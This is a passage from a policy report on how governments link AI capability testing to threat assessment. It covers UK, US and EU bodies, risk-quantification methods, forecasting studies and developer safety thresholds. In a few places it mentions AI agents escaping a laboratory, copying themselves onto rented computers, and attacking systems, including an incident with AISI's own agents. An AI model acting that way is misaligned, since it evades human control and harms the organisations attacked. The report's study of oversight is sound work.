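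The government also said it would look at how people could identify and report near misses, and would consider adding AI risks to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. These were plans to study the matter, and they leave an important gap. The bill would require essential services, data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a British hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack but might not know that an agent was responsible. The developer might know, but as ministers have described the bill, it would not have to tell anyone in Britain.

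The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed this among ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November. Others were the lack of legal powers to test models and to halt a release. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. New powers might be hard to enforce, since most leading developers are American or Chinese. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then release the model elsewhere first, or publish it for anyone to download.

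### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

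Their main conclusion, about which they "remain highly uncertain", was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). In the same letter, they repeated AISI's doubling times for cyber tasks and said that the strongest models released since February were improving even faster (Woollacott, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, 2026).

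The directors went beyond reporting test results and judged how dangerous the current course was, which is closer to a threat assessment. But the passages that Burnham read out included no probability, so readers can't tell whether "could" means a 5% chance or a 50% chance. NCSC would have had to choose a term from the yardstick.

Burnham read from the letter the next day to the Liaison Committee, whose members chair other Commons committees, and had it published that afternoon. Byrne (2026) gives a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In it, Burnham quoted the directors' uncertainty in full, then added in his own words that the prospect of recursive self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed those words to AISI's letter.

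The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), said that "we could be approaching" such a moment but left out AISI's main qualification, that it was highly uncertain. Within a day, a reader of the news could have learned that AISI had found self-improving AI to be much closer.

Burnham also told the committee that NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, but the increase is probably too large for that to be the only cause. In the same session, Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

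The letter and the attack figures concern different dangers. More criminals using AI is evidence that models are capable and easy to get, but it is very little evidence of whether a company will be able to control a model that helps to build its successor. The prime minister presented both kinds of evidence together in public, and a listener could easily have taken the attacks as support for AISI's warning about control.

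### What does a direct letter show?

The timing of the letter suggests that the directors may have written it mainly so that Burnham had something to quote and publish. He was preparing to lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wanted an agreement on AI. He had talked to AISI in the preceding days, and on the Saturday he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The letter could instead be a sign that AISI's warnings weren't getting through by the usual routes, but that explanation is more complicated.

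Until the end of September, AISI also had an unusually direct route to the prime minister, because Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) explains that Leung then stepped back to part-time roles for personal reasons, and that a new adviser would follow "in due course". Such a channel is fast, but it depends on one person, and sceptical analysts from other agencies may not have reviewed warnings sent through it, as they would a judgement of the Joint Intelligence Committee.

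A better reason to think something was missing is that AISI's directors had no obvious regular assessment in which to tell the government that humans might lose control of AI. The risk register has no scored entry for loss of control, and NCSC's job is cyber security. A letter was a sensible solution, but nobody has a duty to update it, so if AISI's view changes in March, ministers may still be quoting the one from November.

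On the day he published the letter, Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair and which will deal with both the opportunities and the dangers. Its ministers could hear from AISI and NCSC together and ask them for a joint judgement, which would be an improvement. The ministers can't write that judgement themselves, and because the committee will discuss growth as well as danger, it will need somebody else to keep the two subjects apart in the analysis.

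### Classified tests in the United States

CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The department created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, without an act of Congress. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and asked it to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities, and assess foreign AI systems. CAISI collects no intelligence, so it depends on other agencies to learn what attackers are doing.

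Two decisions in late 2024 were meant to help with that. In October, a national security memorandum from President Biden split the testing according to secrecy:

- The Commerce Department's institute would run voluntary, unclassified tests.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also protects sensitive government networks, would run classified tests of hacking ability.
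- The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, would test for nuclear and radiological risks.

The split makes sense because a good test of whether a model can help someone build a nuclear bomb would contain secrets. In November the institute set up a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments, to share expertise and run tests together.

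In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI and told officials to review what agencies had done under it. Much of the division of work remained in place. Lutnick told CAISI to keep working with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies. In August 2025 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency was still working with Anthropic on a filter that detects dangerous questions about nuclear technology. The NSA's role in testing AI models for hacking ability has become more important.

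Trump expanded this work in an order of 2 June 2026. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber defence agency, CISA, had 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that the NSA administers the tests and that the government can review models before release. Austin and Barsky (2026) thought the order gave the NSA and the Treasury central oversight roles. CAISI is not one of the three agencies, though they may well rely on its experience.

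Companies take part voluntarily. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause saying the order creates no mandatory licensing of new models. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. Unlike a developer dealing with AISI, an American developer that declines a voluntary test therefore has reason to worry about what the government might do next.

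The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Some secrecy is justified, because if the NSA published its tests, developers could train their models to pass them and foreign agencies would learn what the Americans consider dangerous. But outside scientists can't check the tests, and foreign governments can't tell how a model's classification compares with their own results. The administration could publish the number of attempts, the kind of defences and the limits on computing power without revealing the tasks.

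The NSA has a clear advantage over AISI because it can compare a model's results with intelligence about real attackers without passing either to another organisation. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks. A model that is very good at hacking is both a danger to American companies and a useful tool for the NSA, so its staff may have mixed feelings about telling a developer to weaken it. GCHQ, NCSC's parent, also both defends networks and breaks into them.

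Some members of Congress want a regulator with a basis in law. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, about which Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* was hopeful and doubtful at once. By 4 December, according to the same publication's *The strongest AI bills yet*, there were three major proposals:

| Proposal | What it would do |
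|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Create a regulator but set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models |

None of these proposals is law. Each would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. Evaluators inside the companies would be particularly useful for judging the risk of losing control of a model, because they could see how it behaves during training, before any outside tester gets it. They would still need intelligence agencies to tell them which outsiders were trying to steal or misuse the model.

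### Strong powers and little intelligence in Europe

The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission, acting through this office, powers over general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

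The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists, who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the EU, or that it is powerful enough to fall under the strictest rules. They have to give their facts and reasons in writing. The office then decides whether to investigate.

This is a more formal handoff than AISI's letter. The scientists don't work for the office, the law specifies what an alert must contain, and the scientists can issue one without a prime minister's invitation. But the Act doesn't require anyone to publish an alert, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the panel has issued one. The office is also under less pressure to respond to a warning that can stay private.

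The EU's bigger weakness is in assessing threats. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, which keep their own intelligence agencies and choose what to share. The scientific panel may know that a model can break into a hospital's network without knowing that a particular gang is trying to do it. An intelligence officer in Paris or Warsaw might know about the gang but have no reason to contact the AI Office. ENISA publishes a yearly report on cyber threats, but bases it largely on open sources.

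The AI Office therefore has the power to act on a threat judgement but few means of making one. This matters less for loss of control, because developers hold the best evidence and the office can legally demand it.

### One test for two governments

The British and American institutes can measure AI capabilities together more easily than their governments can assess threats together. In July 2026 the institutes tested Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July, after which anyone could download and run it. The results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) were ready in about a week.

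TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 finished the 32-step network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview in April. That difference could easily be due to chance. If the two models were equally good, Mythos Preview would still come out ahead by at least this much about 29% of the time.

A different test showed a much larger gap between the models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models produced full exploits, meaning working attacks on a software flaw, in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 produced none.

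Someone comparing American and Chinese progress would conclude that Kimi K3 was well behind, but a threat analyst would care more that it had finished the network attack at all. An attacker who has the weights can run the model as often as they can afford, and no company can monitor them or cut off their access. If the true success rate is 10%, an attacker needs 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success against an undefended network like the simulated one.

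The AI Security Institute (AISI) stated the limits of its test in its conclusion. The Decoder quotes AISI as saying that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access. A minister could repeat that sentence without misleading anyone. The assessment was preliminary, and AISI intended to test the model again after the release of its weights.

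Readers might have discounted a finding by CAISI alone that a Chinese model was behind, because CAISI has instructions to assess foreign rivals' AI and belongs to a government that wants American models to win. AISI has less at stake, so its involvement made the finding more credible. But both institutes relied on the same ten attempts at the network attack, so an analyst should count that result only once.

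They could share and publish the measurement quickly because it involved an invented company with no secrets to protect. A joint judgement about who would use Kimi K3 would have been harder because the two countries have different enemies and know different things about their own companies' defences, and because their agencies would have had to reveal something about their sources.

### How close should the institutes be to security agencies?

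People who want AISI close to the security agencies argue that testers with no knowledge of real attacks will test the wrong things. NCSC's help in designing Zero Energy supports this argument, as does the work on AI agents, for which the two bodies will need to have agreed in advance who does what. Staff with agency experience can also help, such as Adam Beaumont, who directed AISI in 2025 and had been GCHQ's chief AI officer.

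Critics worry most about secrecy, and the American framework shows that the worry is realistic, since the NSA now runs important tests that nobody outside can check. AISI has been more open so far. In 2026 it published results, test limits and open-source tools. It also reported the attack by its own agents within a week of it happening, and in October it published an investigation into why the model responsible had behaved that way. Outsiders can't see what AISI has held back, but an institute under heavy pressure to keep quiet would probably not have publicized its own security failure.

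Critics also object that the new remit is too narrow. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, criticised Kyle's 2025 decision to drop bias from it. If a benefits system wrongly rejects disabled applicants, an institute focused on weapons and hacking is unlikely to notice. AISI's research is broader than its name suggests. Beaumont describes a study of how AI persuades people, with more than 76,000 participants, and AISI has also examined whether chatbots misinform voters and how AI affects productivity at work. Bias is still largely missing from its research, and another part of government would have to cover it.

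Companies have kept cooperating with AISI since it was renamed as a security institute, despite fears that they would stop. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have both signed new agreements with it since then, though they might have been more careful about giving GCHQ the same access. Companies can be guarded with independent scientists too. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's publication about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

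AISI's scientific independence is harder to judge. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that AISI should become an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers. It also argued against making AISI a regulator, because that would threaten its reputation as a trusted source of expertise. Burnham instead moved it into the department closest to him. The move gave AISI more influence, as the November letter shows, and ministers more say over its budget, priorities and possibly timing.

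The letter doesn't show whether AISI is still independent, because its warning suited a prime minister who was about to ask the G20 for an agreement on AI safety. A better test will be whether AISI's scientists publish when they find that a danger is smaller than ministers have said, or that a model the government wants to use is unsafe.

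## Which methods turn capability evidence into a threat estimate?

An analyst who knows a test's result and the conditions it was run under still has to estimate how much harm will follow. NCSC publishes its estimate as a term on the probability yardstick, without a calculation that readers can check. Some researchers want analysts to show each step in numbers. Others think governments should prepare for AI emergencies without waiting for a reliable estimate, which may never be possible.

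### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage risks from AI, published a method for turning test scores into estimates of damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyber attacks there were 560 possible combinations, which the researchers cut to nine.
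2. Break each scenario into factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, mainly from records of past attacks.
4. Pick a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, to indicate how far AI could change each factor.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if AI could solve progressively harder tasks on that benchmark.
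6. Run a simulation that combines the experts' ranges into a range for annual damage.

The researchers name one task and ask the experts to assume it is the hardest that an AI system can reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess for the factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and make a second, private estimate.

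The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. Nobody has to add a safety margin to each factor, so the margins can't compound, and a minister can decide at the end how cautious to be.

The method could also shorten the delay between a test and a threat assessment. Once experts have linked benchmark tasks to the factors, an analyst can enter a new model's score and get an estimate the same day. But the estimate will be only as good as those links, which will need revising as defences and criminal methods change.

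### A ransomware example

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to all nine cyber scenarios and published one in detail. In that scenario, criminal gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75–250 employees through flaws in software connected to the internet. They copy the company's data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

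To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers started with about 700 criminal groups that use rented ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person gangs and that 40% of those gangs attacked companies of this size. They then assumed that 40% of the gangs attacking such companies both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the gangs that did both got in through software flaws. That left about ten gangs. The 40% figure for stealing and encrypting data was particularly uncertain, because published figures for how often ransomware attacks involve data theft ranged from 30% to 96%. Using 80% instead would have doubled the estimates of the number of gangs and the total damage.

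The researchers had three estimates of how many attacks a gang attempts in a year: 150 based on the staff time available, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income a gang needs. They settled on 200. The estimate of 350 assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed, but they later put the success rate at 6.4%, which would have raised that estimate to about 550.

The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at nine steps, which range from 50% for running malicious code to 90% for collecting the data. A successful attack costs the victim $815,000 on average, including $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom. The average ransom is this low because only about 30% of victims pay. If ten gangs each made 200 attempts a year and 6.4% succeeded, at a cost of about $0.8 million per success, the annual damage would be $102 million.

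One cybersecurity expert reviewed each set of estimates made without AI. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer 12 probabilities, including three they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. That is reassuring, but a reviewer is more likely to spot a planted error than a plausible figure based on poor data.

The researchers then needed estimates of how AI would change the factors. A human expert has to make about 50 estimates for a single scenario, so they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. This table combines the most likely values from these simulated experts in the same simple way:

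| Factor | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Cost of each success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Annual damage | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

No single factor changes dramatically, but together the changes multiply the damage by about 2.5 with late-2025 AI and by almost six with AI that solves every task.

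With the AI of October 2025, the simulation instead puts the most likely annual damage at $103 million, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. The $103 million and the original $102 million come from different calculations, so their closeness doesn't mean that AI made no difference. Several of the experts' ranges extend much further below the most likely value than above it. For example, the chance of getting into the network is most likely 66% but could be as low as 18%. The simulation rarely draws a high value for all nine steps at once, so its most likely success rate is 1.6%, compared with 11% in the table.

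Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, which supports that advice. Their work is more useful for finding out where experts disagree and which assumptions matter most.

The estimates also leave out several things that could change them:

- Defenders don't improve, and every attacker has an AI model without safeguards. Both assumptions could make the damage too high.
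- Better odds of success don't attract more gangs, and the experts' ranges describe average damage, so rare disasters may not count for enough. These could make it too low.
- Some benchmarks have little to do with the factor. The researchers linked the size of the ransom to a hacking benchmark because it includes encryption tasks, but they acknowledge that ransom size probably doesn't depend much on either of their benchmarks.

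The method is also hard to apply to new kinds of harm. If an attack has never happened, the number without AI is zero, so an analyst can't estimate the effect of AI by multiplying that number. The researchers expect the method to work for loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks.

### How well do experts judge uplift?

The weakest step is asking experts how a benchmark score would change an attacker's chances. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI in the ransomware scenario, and nine accepted. The nine disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the starting estimate without it, which the expert had apparently ignored. Another gave the same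 answer for every task.

An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to be less certain and give a wider range. Some of the nine experts did this, but others hardly did.

The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human ones, differing by 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts therefore expected a much larger increase in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more, but all five were the same AI model with different instructions, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

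In the espionage scenario, the simulated experts' estimates implied that AI would reduce the damage done by the most skilled state hackers. They argued that AI tools could mislead such hackers and slow them down. But part of the reduction arose because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which had long upper tails that raised the average. Without those tails, the average fell even where the typical value barely changed.

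Forecasts about biology are easier to check because Hong and colleagues have since tested how much AI helps novices in a laboratory. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the three central tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The 77 included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

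| | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Chance could explain the forecasting error for the internet group, whose true success rate could plausibly be as high as 15%. It is a poor explanation for the AI group, whose true rate is plausibly no higher than about 13%, less than half the median forecast. Most forecasters therefore overestimated how well novices would do with AI.

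The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because specialists find it hard to imagine how beginners go wrong. But only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. One trial is not enough to show that governments should ask superforecasters instead of scientists.

Parry and colleagues note that AI has improved faster on benchmarks than most forecasters expected. Forecasts of test scores may be too low while forecasts of what people can do with the models are too high, so an official can't correct expert forecasts by raising or lowering all of them.

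Estimating the chance of an epidemic from laboratory skill is even harder. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The laboratory trial is a reason to be cautious about that fivefold increase.

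The people who predicted the trial results also estimated the risk of a deliberate or accidental human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. Their median estimate was also 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial results, 26 lowered their estimates, 9 raised them and 30 made no change. The median fell to 0.2%.

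This small change may be reasonable, because the trial tested novices with models from mid-2025, while an outbreak in 2028 could involve trained scientists, better models or a laboratory accident. The forecasters said that even a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful would raise their median estimate to only 0.7%.

The range of answers also became much narrower in the second survey. The forecasters had by then seen one another's answers as well as the trial results, so some may have moved towards the group. Nobody can easily check whether the second set of answers was more accurate, because an event with a 0.2% annual chance happens on average about once in 500 years.

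### Measuring the distance to harm

When numbers would be mostly guesswork, analysts can describe what an attacker still lacks. CSIS pictures an attacker's resources as a ladder and adds a gate, which marks the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The gate's height represents how hard that point is to reach. CSIS wants evaluators to record what the actor already has, which obstacle the AI model weakens, and what human work and physical barriers remain. It also wants them to ask whether the same ability would help defenders.

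CSIS describes a study in which researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The researchers needed expert staff, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and a laboratory. A similar tool might bring a hostile state's laboratory closer to designing a dangerous virus but barely help a novice with a laptop, a difference that a single score for the model would not show.

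This approach helps analysts identify which barriers are worth protecting, such as checks on people who order DNA. But it doesn't show how many actors are close to overcoming those barriers or whether any of them want to, so two analysts could agree on everything an attacker lacks and still disagree tenfold about the chance of an attack. It can also mislead readers who treat every barrier as equal, since one missing material may matter more than all the knowledge that AI supplies.

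### Acting when a model crosses a threshold

An if-then commitment ties an action to a test result. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can carry out a certain kind of cyber attack without specified safeguards. Nobody has to predict when a model will reach that level, and the company has less room to argue about what to do when one does. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability is part of such a policy.

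Setting a capability threshold involves a threat estimate, even if nobody writes it down. A company that sets a high threshold assumes that models below it are safe enough. Murray and colleagues object that developers who measure only capability can't tell how much a safeguard reduces risk or whether it is sufficient. Separate thresholds may also miss two abilities that are harmless alone but dangerous together.

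Developers could answer some of these objections by publishing the reasoning behind their thresholds, but few do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of 12 companies with 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or explained how a model could lead to harm. Meta describes an AI system taking over a fully updated company network without human help, and lists the abilities this would require. No company published probability or severity scores for its scenarios.

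Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

These scores warrant some caution because some of the SaferAI researchers who wrote the review also developed the quantitative method, and their criteria reward companies for using numbers. The review also covers only published policies, and a company may have good reason to keep a detailed account of a possible attack private. For Anthropic, it covers the May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. But the finding that no company published probabilities doesn't depend on how the researchers scored the policies.

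A company can also change its thresholds, and an if-then commitment is of little use if the company can remove a threshold once a model meets it. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft policy included specific thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released that July, had already exceeded the draft thresholds for cyber ability.

### Preparing without a forecast

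*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments shouldn't base their preparations on predicting which AI threat will come first. In this approach, which defence and emergency planners use, a "capability" is something a government can do, such as making a cloud company shut down a model. "Response" is a clearer word when AI capabilities are also under discussion.

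Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency shut the computers down. If they have no answers, they have found a gap in their preparations.

The planners first collect varied scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues used four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyber attacks. Within each class they combined three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations. This is meant to stop planners from choosing only the scenarios they already worry about. American emergency planners once based a list of responses on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list was skewed towards terrorism.

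The planners then judge whether each response applies in each scenario, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others. Finally, they choose a rule for setting priorities. A "no-regret" rule, for example, favours responses that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, while another rule might count only responses that would stop the crisis.

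In a pilot, most rules ranked mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries among the top responses. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this result holds up, a government could start preparing before it has agreed on how likely each threat is or how much risk to accept.

When the researchers counted only responses that would stop the crisis, however, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios. Containing an AI system already in use came first, at 32%. A government that followed the more common ranking could be well coordinated but unable to stop the system causing the harm.

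The pilot is also too small to guide spending. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 responses on their list, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They describe the results as illustrative. A larger panel that included people who run emergency services or cloud companies might rank the responses quite differently.

Part of their case against forecasting also relies on the outdated claim that the British risk assessment covers only the next two years and excludes risks below a minimum likelihood. Their broader objection is better supported, because the forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk differed by orders of magnitude.

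Capability-based planning doesn't entirely avoid judgements about likelihood. The researchers gave every scenario equal weight, so a response that helps in two far-fetched scenarios ranks above one that helps in a single probable scenario. They also chose the most severe scenario when several fitted the same combination, which favours responses to extreme events.

The exact probability of a scenario hardly matters for cheap responses that help in many situations, such as agreeing in advance which agency takes charge. For expensive responses, officials can work out how likely a scenario would have to be to justify the cost. Suppose a system for shutting down AI agents costs £50 million a year and would prevent a £10 billion loss in one scenario. It pays for itself if that scenario has at least a 0.5% chance of happening each year. Officials who think the chance is between 1% and 10% can buy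 the system without agreeing on an exact figure. If their range is 0.01% to 1%, they need a better forecast or a decision about how much to pay for insurance.

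## How should the two functions be joined?

A government can merge its AI testers with its threat analysts, keep them apart, or connect them in some looser way. There are five main options:

- A merged body tests models and also judges the danger.
- Separate bodies send each other reports.
- Separate bodies lend staff to a fusion centre, which writes one shared assessment.
- Separate bodies sign a joint estimate and record any disagreement.
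- Separate bodies agree in advance which results will force a reassessment.

| Arrangement | Lost meaning | Lag | Miscounted uncertainty | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged body | Little | Short | Margins are easy to track, but everyone may share the same blind spots | Weak | High at first, because of the reorganisation |
| Exchanged reports | A lot | Long | Likely, since neither side sees the other's margins | Strong | Low |
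| Fusion centre | Little | Short | Less likely if staff work from one set of estimates | Fair, since staff still belong to their own organisations | Moderate |
| Joint estimate | Some | Long, because the bodies must negotiate | Less likely, and readers can see disagreements | Strong | Moderate |
| Triggers | A lot, unless the bodies also talk | Short, but only for dangers somebody foresaw | Likely | Strong | Low |

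These ratings are rough because they rest on a few cases. A government can also combine several arrangements. Britain mostly relies on reports and conversations between AISI and NCSC.

### Companies that judge their own models

The big AI companies are the clearest examples of a merged body. Each tests its own models and decides how dangerous they are, so nobody has to interpret another organisation's report. The Frontier Model Forum describes how closely the two jobs can fit together. Experts work out what stops people from carrying out a particular attack, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and testers check whether the model removes that obstacle. If it does, they may simulate much of the attack with and without the model to measure the difference.

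On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside analysis of the previous version, explains that a model crosses CB-2 if it could replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and use a novel weapon. Anthropic already treated several of its models as crossing the lower threshold, which concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons.

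The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of one exercise behind the November judgement. The 32 participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either rare earths or viruses that infect bacteria, and 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated it would take 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which ideas were new.

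Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but wanted to know what score would have. Without that number, readers can't tell whether 3 out of 10 was far below the threshold or just under it. Mowshowitz also expected some future model to make a sudden jump, and was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

The results give good reason for this doubt, because the teams had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model. If somebody fixes those tools after the release, the same model could become much more useful at a time when nobody has planned a new test.

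Anthropic also relies on small groups of experts. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes that only three gave feedback on how far Mythos 5.1 would help with chemical weapons. If three in ten suitable experts would notice a dangerous ability, a panel of three would miss it 34% of the time, and a panel of ten 3% of the time. Such panels are also slow to organise, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks after its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

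### The conflict of interest

Anthropic sets the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results and earns money from the model. When a model crosses a threshold, the company often has to add safeguards, which can delay a release or annoy customers.

The company can also change its own rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes to its safety policy. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests that same month. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless requests, and it still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Both changes may have been improvements, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has changed a rule because the new one is better or because it is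 more convenient.

There is no sign that this conflict changed the November judgement. Mowshowitz agreed with it, and the outside reviewers agreed with the similar judgement on Mythos 5.1, but they all relied on evidence Anthropic had chosen to publish. The reviewers were particularly concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside groups a near-final version to check for other dangers. They proposed that an independent assessor see all the private data and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

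Outside measurements make it easier to challenge a company's judgements. Mowshowitz disputed another of Anthropic's November judgements, about whether AI was speeding up AI research enough to cross a separate threshold, and could cite METR's estimate that AI was making such research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. There was no comparable outside figure for biology.

A government body that did both forecasting and threat assessment would have a milder conflict of interest than an AI developer, because it would have no model to sell, but it would still have earlier warnings to defend.

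### How Britain joined weather and river forecasting

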